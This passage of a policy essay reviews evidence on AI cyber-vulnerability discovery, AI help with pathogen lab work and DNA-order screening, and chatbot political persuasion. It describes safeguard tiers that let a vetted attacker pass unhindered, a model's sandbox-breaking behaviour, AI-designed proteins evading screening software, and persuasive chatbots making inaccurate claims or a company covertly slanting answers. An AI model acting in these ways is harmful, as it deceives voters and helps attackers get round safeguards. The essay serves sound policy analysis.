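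The experience of curl, the data-transfer program, suggests how much work the reports create for maintainers. Anthropic sent the project 45 reports. Of the 34 that Garrity's November analysis covers, the maintainers had classed 19 as not being vulnerabilities and 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities, and were still assessing 9. So about three quarters of the reports they had decided on were not security flaws, but somebody still had to read each one. The maintainers changed how they handle minor reports because of the growing volume. But Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, has also credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that the project fixed in October, so ignoring the reports would have been a mistake.

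Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. This is much higher than curl's results would suggest, partly because Anthropic counts a finding as real if the bug exists, even when someone had already reported it or the maintainer would never fix it. Curl's maintainers instead considered whether the bug would help an attacker. Curl is a hard case too, because it is unusually well tested and its easy flaws were fixed long ago. Maintainers also gave lower severity ratings than Claude did. Where both ratings were available in September, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

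### Why repairs kept pace in one place and fell behind in the other

Mosk's results and the open-source backlog can both be accurate because they cover different sets of flaws. A company usually publishes a flaw when it has a patch ready, so a flaw still waiting for an engineer doesn't appear in most of Mosk's data, however long it has waited. He can show that the flaws that made it through the process did so as fast as before. Anthropic's dashboard starts counting much earlier, so it also includes the flaws that are still waiting.

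There may also be a large backlog inside the companies. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, but Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month, of every severity, from all 13 firms. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic raised its claim to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That is roughly two years' worth of entries in the public catalogue, which gained about 176,000 flaws from software makers worldwide between January 2024 and October 2026. Companies needn't publish flaws in their internal systems, which could explain some of the difference. The claim also rests on a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it.

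The other difference is who does the repairs. Microsoft can pay more engineers to fix its own code. Anthropic reported that customers using Claude Security, a scanning product built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributed the speed to customers fixing their own code. Firefox helps test this explanation because it is open-source but has paid developers. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single version of the browser. Being open-source did not prevent those repairs, so other open-source projects are probably short of paid time.

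This changes what a programme like Glasswing should pay for. Its launch budget allowed 25 times as much for use of the model as for donations to open-source organisations. Many partners use the model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else. Anthropic has since formed a partnership to help maintainers sort through reports, and in October it began offering scans to projects that ask for them. Scanning only the projects that ask seems a sensible change, since those maintainers have at least said they want the findings.

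### The people left outside

Fixing software restricts nobody, but Glasswing combined it with a limit on release. For the first months, honest researchers could use Mythos Preview only if their employer was a partner. Glasswing was therefore a restrictive measure, although Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and halted nothing. The restriction also gave defenders their head start. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, attackers could have searched the same code on the same day, and they need only one unpatched flaw.

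A better criticism is that Anthropic should not have excluded Chinese firms. Criminals take over large numbers of routers and cameras made by these firms and use them as networks of infected devices, so a weak router can harm people who never bought one. But there are also serious reasons to exclude the firms. A group sponsored by the Chinese state had already used Claude for espionage, and Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. Anthropic could reduce the problem without giving these firms the model, by scanning their products itself and reporting what it finds. The ministry would still learn of the flaws, but probably not long before everyone else learned of the patches.

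Hospitals, schools and small firms mostly run software that other people write, so they depend on their suppliers having access. A hospital with up-to-date Windows computers benefits from Microsoft's access even if it doesn't know Glasswing exists, but its patient-records system gets no such benefit if the small supplier wasn't invited. The hospital also benefits only if it installs the patches, and there are now many more of them. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many as usual. Each patch needs testing on machines that doctors may be using at the time.

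Delaying updates also becomes riskier, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with published working exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Mosk saw no matching rise in attacks within three months, but a school two years behind on updates will still be exposed to these flaws long after his data end.

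Giving a hospital direct access to a hacking model would rarely be enough, because the hospital would also need staff who could use it. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes OpenAI's plan to reach such organizations through managed security providers, outside companies that look after their customers' systems. That is probably the only practical route for a small town's water utility. But one provider may have access to hundreds of customers' systems, so a criminal who breaks into the provider, or abuses the remote-control tools it relies on, gets access to all of them.

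Money would help more directly. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Free access to a model doesn't pay to replace an old scanner whose maker no longer issues patches. The useful measure of such a pledge would be how quickly participating hospitals and utilities install critical updates, compared with similar ones that haven't joined.

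### Looser filters for everyone else

By November the public could use a model of this class with filters on it. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.2 and to the public as Claude Fable 5.2. Fable blocks dangerous work such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. When it blocks a security question, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

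Anthropic has tried to narrow these filters so that they block fewer honest users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, but the fall in blocks can't confirm this. For example, if the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them from attackers, and the new one blocks 450, the filter still stops attackers as well as before if those 450 include all 50 of their requests, but it has become weaker if they include only 30, and the total is the same in both cases.

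For vetted users, the protection depends mostly on the vetting. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, another of its recent models, on 50 hacking tasks under the rules for different types of customers. For unverified users, the filters blocked every task at the first request. In the tier for purely defensive work, they blocked 46. In the tier for people authorised to attack systems as a test, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Legitimate testers need this access, but a criminal who passes the identity check, or steals the account of someone who has, meets almost no further obstacle.

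Anthropic has a commercial reason to block less, because false alarms annoy paying customers. It also has a good public reason, because the small firms and volunteer maintainers whom Glasswing left out depend on the filtered model. Outside testers could send the same disguised attacks and ordinary repair jobs to Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 to find out whether these users are getting more help without any loss of safety.

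## AI help with pathogens, and the screening of DNA orders

Project Glasswing depended on software makers fixing flaws within weeks. Defences against disease rarely arrive that fast. A new vaccine takes months at best, and an outbreak can spread worldwide in that time. The worst case is also far more harmful than a stolen database. So far, though, the evidence concerns what people might manage with AI's help, not attacks anyone has carried out.

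AI could contribute to such an attack in two ways. It could help novices do laboratory work that trained virologists already do, which would make a known danger available to a new kind of actor. Or it could design a biological agent that has never existed, which would be a new type of harm and would require a new ability. Researchers have studied the first possibility in randomised trials. The best evidence on the second comes from an experiment with viruses that infect only bacteria.

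### What novices managed in the laboratory

Models do very well on written tests of virology. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, on the same sort of test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55 to 61% on their own. The novices had older models, which explains some of the gap between their score and that of the latest models, but novices may also fail to get the best answer out of a model or to recognise it.

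AI has become more helpful with desk work since the first trials. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial with 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. A 2026 trial by the American firm Scale AI used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

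The largest trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

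Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet but no AI. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because the tasks proved much harder than that, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

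Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). Suppose 20 in 100 novices would manage a task with the internet alone. With AI, the best estimate is about 28, but it could be as few as 15 or as many as 52. AI might therefore hinder novices slightly or more than double their success, but a fivefold gain is unlikely. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%.

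Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory.

### Why the result may already be out of date

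The participants used models from mid-2025, and it matters why those models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practising beside someone who already has it. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery and argues that instructions were never the hard part, so a machine that supplies better ones adds little. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group grew less confident in its chatbots over the weeks.

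The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the advice was often wrong. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate answers. Repeating the trial with current models could show a much larger effect if errors were the main obstacle, but might show a similar one if the obstacle was manual skill.

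The trial gives some support to each side. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult because it relies on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. That fits the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, and heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

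The trial left out much of what an attacker would find hard, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But most of them were students working four hours a day, and an attacker might be more determined and have longer. The trial is a good measure of what mid-2025 models did for ordinary beginners, but the paper reporting it warns against using it to estimate the worst case.

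AI companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone has better data. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than that the models do provide such help. It is hard to see how a company could rule it out with an interval that reaches 2.62 for models already a year old. Anthropic has since let SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, review the unredacted chemical and biological section of its February 2026 risk report. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists this review.

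### Viruses designed by a model

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI models had designed complete, working virus genomes. *Science* published the study in August 2026, and NPR's *Researchers have successfully used AI to create brand new viruses* (2026) describes the work as the first time anyone had generated novel viruses with AI in a laboratory. The team chose viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Of the 285 designs the team made and tested, 16 produced viruses that multiplied and killed their hosts, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*.

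Scientists have been able to build viruses from known genomes for years. Having a model propose the genome, in which every gene has to work with the others, was new. Some of the resulting viruses reproduced faster than the natural one the team had started from. One contained a protein from a more distant relative, a swap that human engineers had tried without success. All were still close relatives of natural viruses.

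The study shows that a model can design a small working genome in a well-understood family of viruses, at least when experts train it for the purpose and test hundreds of its proposals. It is much weaker evidence about human pathogens, because the team never attempted to design one, and a virus that kills bacteria in a dish doesn't have to get past an immune system or spread from one person to another. The 94% failure rate also limits the method, because the researchers had to make every design to find out which ones worked. A novice wouldn't get much from a method that needed so much expert work.

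The developers of the Evo models that the team used had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. The models remained useful for much of biology, including work on viruses that kill bacteria, which may be able to treat infections that are otherwise hard to cure. But the exclusion protects only as long as nobody trains a similar model on the missing data.

### Compared with what?

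Anyone estimating a model's marginal risk must choose a baseline. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, instead compares the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. In a small trial, novices used one model or the other to write plans, on paper only, for producing a dangerous virus, and assessors scored the plans against 14 criteria. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because it didn't measure what either model adds to the internet, and its sample was too small to tell the models apart, let alone rule out material uplift from either.

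There is a serious argument for using a rival's model as the baseline when judging the risk of a new one. If an attacker can already download something just as helpful, withholding the new model inconveniences honest users without stopping the attacker. But the baseline rises with every release. If five companies release models in turn, and each model makes a successful attack 20% more likely than the one before, the fifth makes a successful attack about 2.5 times as likely as it was before the first release.

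| Release | Increase over the previous release | Risk compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1.20 times |
| Second | 20% | 1.44 times |
| Third | 20% | 1.73 times |
| Fourth | 20% | 2.07 times |
| Fifth | 20% | 2.49 times |

If a regulator approved any model that added less than 25%, all five would pass without any company being careless or dishonest, and the risk would end up about two and a half times as high as at the start. Five more such releases would bring it to more than six times the original.

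Trials would be unlikely to detect this increase either. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the internet group completed the core tasks 6.6% of the time. Researchers would need about 6,000 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one fifth in that rate at the usual level of significance. Each company could therefore run a trial with about 75 novices in each group and truthfully report no significant difference from the previous model, even if its new model raised the rate by a fifth.

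A fixed baseline, such as the internet before chatbots, avoids this drift but gets harder to reproduce every year. Hong and colleagues already had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show. A fixed baseline also counts the risk added by the first four companies' models against the fifth company. If those four models remain available, refusing the fifth release would lower the risk only from 2.49 to 2.07 times the original.

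Much of the dispute comes from using one of the two baselines where the other belongs. Comparing a new model with rival models shows what refusing one more release would achieve, while comparing it with a fixed starting point shows how much danger society has to prepare for, and therefore how much to spend on defence. Companies have less justification for comparing a new model with their own earlier ones, because they can add safeguards to those models or withdraw them if they run them on their own servers.

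The risk of an outbreak also depends on more than novices' success in a laboratory, because an attacker needs motive, money and materials too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a future repeat of the trial finding that AI multiplied success by five. These are informed guesses, and the experts and forecasters surveyed about Hong and colleagues' trial had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish. But the risk probably would not rise as fast as laboratory success, because so many other obstacles remain.

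### How suppliers check an order

One of those obstacles is getting the DNA. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from a specialist company, and some print shorter pieces on a benchtop machine. A company can check an order before making it, even if the customer used an AI model without safeguards, so screening also works against misuse of open-weight models.

Gammack describes the two-part check from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. For example, a hospital laboratory developing a diagnostic test might order a harmless fragment of a dangerous virus. The software would flag the order, and the company would fill it after confirming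 that the laboratory exists and does this kind of work. If the same order came from someone who could not explain its purpose, the company could refuse it and tell the authorities.

Screening causes some delay for honest customers and does not burden the rest of the public. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make it compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider it one of the most effective and least restrictive measures. They have an interest in saying so, since the work falls on DNA suppliers and not on AI companies, but many suppliers also want compulsory rules. Gammack points out that screening is expensive and that a company that skips it may win the order.

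Screening is much better at recognising known dangers than new ones, because software that looks for resemblance to a list of pathogens struggles with a sequence that does the same harm but looks different. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce such sequences for harmful proteins, and that the screening software then in use did not detect them reliably. Before publishing, they worked with screening companies on patches that greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to work, though some still got through. The team tested the designs only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

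That repair succeeded, and as in Project Glasswing, defenders learned of the gap first. More repairs will probably be needed. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA screening and helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial. They say that because of new laboratory techniques, companies can no longer rely only on screening gene-length orders, and that AI agents may make many current checks inadequate unless they are patched further. Unusually for a measure's main supporters, they also say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

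Nobody can say how many attacks screening has prevented, because a refused order usually leaves no proof of what the customer intended, and attackers deterred by screening never place an order. The most useful evidence would come from outside testers who send suppliers realistic orders and count how many the suppliers catch. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to pass such tests by 2030, and more than 80% to be screening both orders and customers. If both targets were met exactly and independently, about 72% of suppliers would both screen and pass. An attacker would look for a lax supplier, so the charity also wants companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers are lax.

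### Who has to screen

The US government has so far tied its screening rules to research funding. A framework from April 2024 required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

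The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms and argues for going further. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for such rules. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, which must:

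- screen every order above a short minimum length, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify who their customers are
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST approves. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, whereas the old framework relied largely on their own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years. However, NIST's work depends on its funding, and a later president can change the policy.

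The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may well screen everyone, because running two systems would be awkward, but one that serves only private buyers doesn't have to screen anyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

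Closing the first gap would take an act of Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers whether or not the buyer has federal money. It went to committee, and in November NTI was still calling for Congress to combine it with a similar House bill. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, such a law would be precautionary, and it would burden companies that have done nothing wrong. But it would be worthwhile, because it would close an obvious gap through an ordinary legislature, cost most customers little, and leave both AI models and biological research alone.

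The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is meant to reduce misuse while supporting legitimate work, but guidance alone does not compel suppliers to follow it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a biotechnology law, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states before it could become binding.

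National rules also don't apply to suppliers abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes adding screening to the US-China talks on AI. Screening is a promising subject for those talks because neither side would have to give up any AI capability or trust the other's account of its models. Trade may achieve part of the same result without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. That gives large exporters a reason to screen, but not small suppliers that sell only at home.

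### If an outbreak starts anyway

Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. These measures work whether a pathogen is natural, made from a published sequence or designed with a sequence that is in no database, so they are especially valuable against AI-designed agents, where screening is weakest. They would be worth having even if AI added no risk.

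Disease surveillance, such as testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses, gives officials more time to respond. If infections double every four days, officials who notice an outbreak 20 days earlier face one thirty-second as many new cases a day, and may still be able to trace contacts. Preparing for vaccine development in advance shortens the wait for a vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, set out a $3.5 billion plan for 2022 to 2026 with the aim of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even 100 days is a long time at that rate of spread, so hospitals would need protective equipment and staffing plans from the start.

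AI companies are now paying for some of this work. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, and will also try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The budget of up to £300 million has to cover both jobs, and any new vaccine will still need trials and factories before it protects anyone.

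## Chatbots that change political opinions

Researchers have firmer evidence that chatbots can change political opinions than that AI gives novices much help with pathogens, which they still dispute. The evidence on political opinions comes from randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people, but nobody has shown that chatbots have done large-scale harm this way. Propaganda is an old kind of harm, but it would become a new kind if it grew cheap enough for a campaign, a foreign government or a technology company to argue individually with millions of voters at once.

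### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report the largest set of experiments. They paired 76,977 British adults with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Afterward, participants were about 9 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was also 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

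Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive by training a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, this second model chose among at least a dozen candidate replies. This raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any of the safeguards on commercial ones, though they would need a similar collection of conversations for training.

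A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the person's opinions, age or party added less than half a point on average, which should reduce the fear that chatbots will win people over by knowing their individual weaknesses.

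The more persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were rated accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people's opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims they produced were inaccurate.

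The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a model to invent things, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation may run out of good ones.

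### Against debate champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people. Members of the public held typed conversations about British policies with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

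| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

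The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and pace, it did as well as the coached debaters. The experiment's rules probably widened the gap a little, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

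In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money, but giving a few pence is very different from voting. Changing opinions and prompting action may also take different skills. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier study *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act.

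### From an experiment to an election

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find voters who are willing to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. If the chatbot changed the minds of 5% of those 73, as the researchers assumed, it won over about four people.

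Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots were cheaper than video advertisements, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100. This comparison heavily favours the chatbot, because they assumed that it would work as well in real life as in their survey, but that an advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect. That was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter. The models they used, from 2024 and early 2025, did no better than campaign videos in the survey, so a newer model might be more persuasive. But even if the chatbot's effect doubled, it would cost at least $24 per persuaded voter.

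The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of its effect after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The fading matters less for an election than for lasting public opinion, because a campaign can hold its conversations in the final week.

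Rival campaigns may cancel each other out. If two parties' chatbots each talk to 50,000 voters and win over 5% of them, each party gains 2,500 votes and neither gets ahead. If one party has a better model that wins over 7%, it comes out 1,000 votes ahead, which could decide a close local race. Even when the votes cancel out, voters on both sides may be left believing false claims.

These obstacles are much smaller for a company that runs a popular chatbot. Its users already talk to it, sometimes about politics, so the company wouldn't have to pay for their attention. It could also decide which positions its chatbot will argue for, and users would come back often enough to renew the effect as it faded. No experiment has measured the effect of months of slightly slanted answers, but if chatbots ever change opinion on a large scale, it seems more likely to happen this way than through a campaign's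 bot.

### What elections have shown so far

Sceptics point out that ordinary campaigning achieves little. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They think AI is more likely to reinforce people's habits than to transform them.

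Fear is more widespread than demonstrated harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content, and another in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. Neither survey measured whether anyone's vote changed.

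*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) is the closest that researchers have come to studying a real contest. Before the 2024 American presidential election, the study's chatbots moved some of Kamala Harris's supporters towards Donald Trump and some of his towards her. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not appear in a real political environment. The experiment shows that chatbots can influence people even in a bitter campaign, when most have heard the arguments many times, but not that any campaign has used them successfully for this.

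People who are more worried reply that this influence could go unnoticed. Journalists and opponents can watch a television advertisement and answer it, but only the voter and the operator see a private conversation with a chatbot. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations. If these conversations moved an election result by one point, an ordinary opinion poll would miss it, because its margin of error is about three points.

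This is a good reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of harm either. The sceptics have the stronger argument about campaign bots, because the difficulty of getting voters to talk is well documented. Their argument is weaker for popular general-purpose chatbots, because field experiments on leaflets and phone calls provide little evidence about a product that people consult every day.

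### Labels on AI messages

Labeling AI-written messages is an obvious remedy, but it may not make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it had no detectable effect on how much the message persuaded them. The results rule out a loss of more than about 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the average effect.

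The word "expert" may have made the label sound like a recommendation, but Chen and colleagues found that chatbots that introduced themselves simply as AI were as persuasive as those that pretended to be human. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they carried an AI label. However, such judgments are a poor guide to which messages change people's minds.

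Labels fail as a defence against persuasion, but they have other uses. Without a label, 39% of participants thought a person had written the message, 31% thought it was AI, and the rest weren't sure. Someone who knows they are talking to a machine can decide not to argue with it, or ask who is paying for it. Labels would also help platforms and election officials count AI messages. If the law requires a label, a regulator can act against an unlabelled bot without ruling on whether its political claims are true. But labels may not do much to slow the spread of a message, since participants were about as willing to share it whichever label they saw.

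### Warnings before a conversation

Warning people that a chatbot may have been instructed to persuade them works better than labelling it as an AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model set up to change their views. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48% (confidence interval 37 to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for, in addition to the warning, made no significant difference.

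This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, and the warning costs almost nothing. It didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, so they apparently did not just dismiss everything the model wrote. But the paper has not been peer reviewed, and the reduction was only about 2 points on the 100-point scale. Participants read the warning immediately before the conversation and gave their opinions immediately after it, so we don't know whether a warning seen a month earlier would help. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

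In real life, someone also has to deliver the warning. A company could put one in its own chatbot, and a messaging service could show one when a stranger starts to discuss politics. A covert operation running an open-weight model won't warn anyone, so schools and election authorities would have to teach the same lesson in advance. Nobody has tested whether people remember it when they need it.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

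Persuasive chatbots can also do good. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, an effect that still held at a follow-up two months later. This is impressive because many people assume that evidence can't change such beliefs.

But they also cite a 2026 experiment in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The technique helps whoever uses it. A corrective chatbot, like a campaign's, has difficulty finding people willing to talk, and committed believers may be the least willing. A public health agency could still avoid most of this problem by offering a chatbot to people who visit its website with questions about a vaccine. Warnings might weaken these conversations too, since people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether their warning does this.

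### More accurate or slower answers

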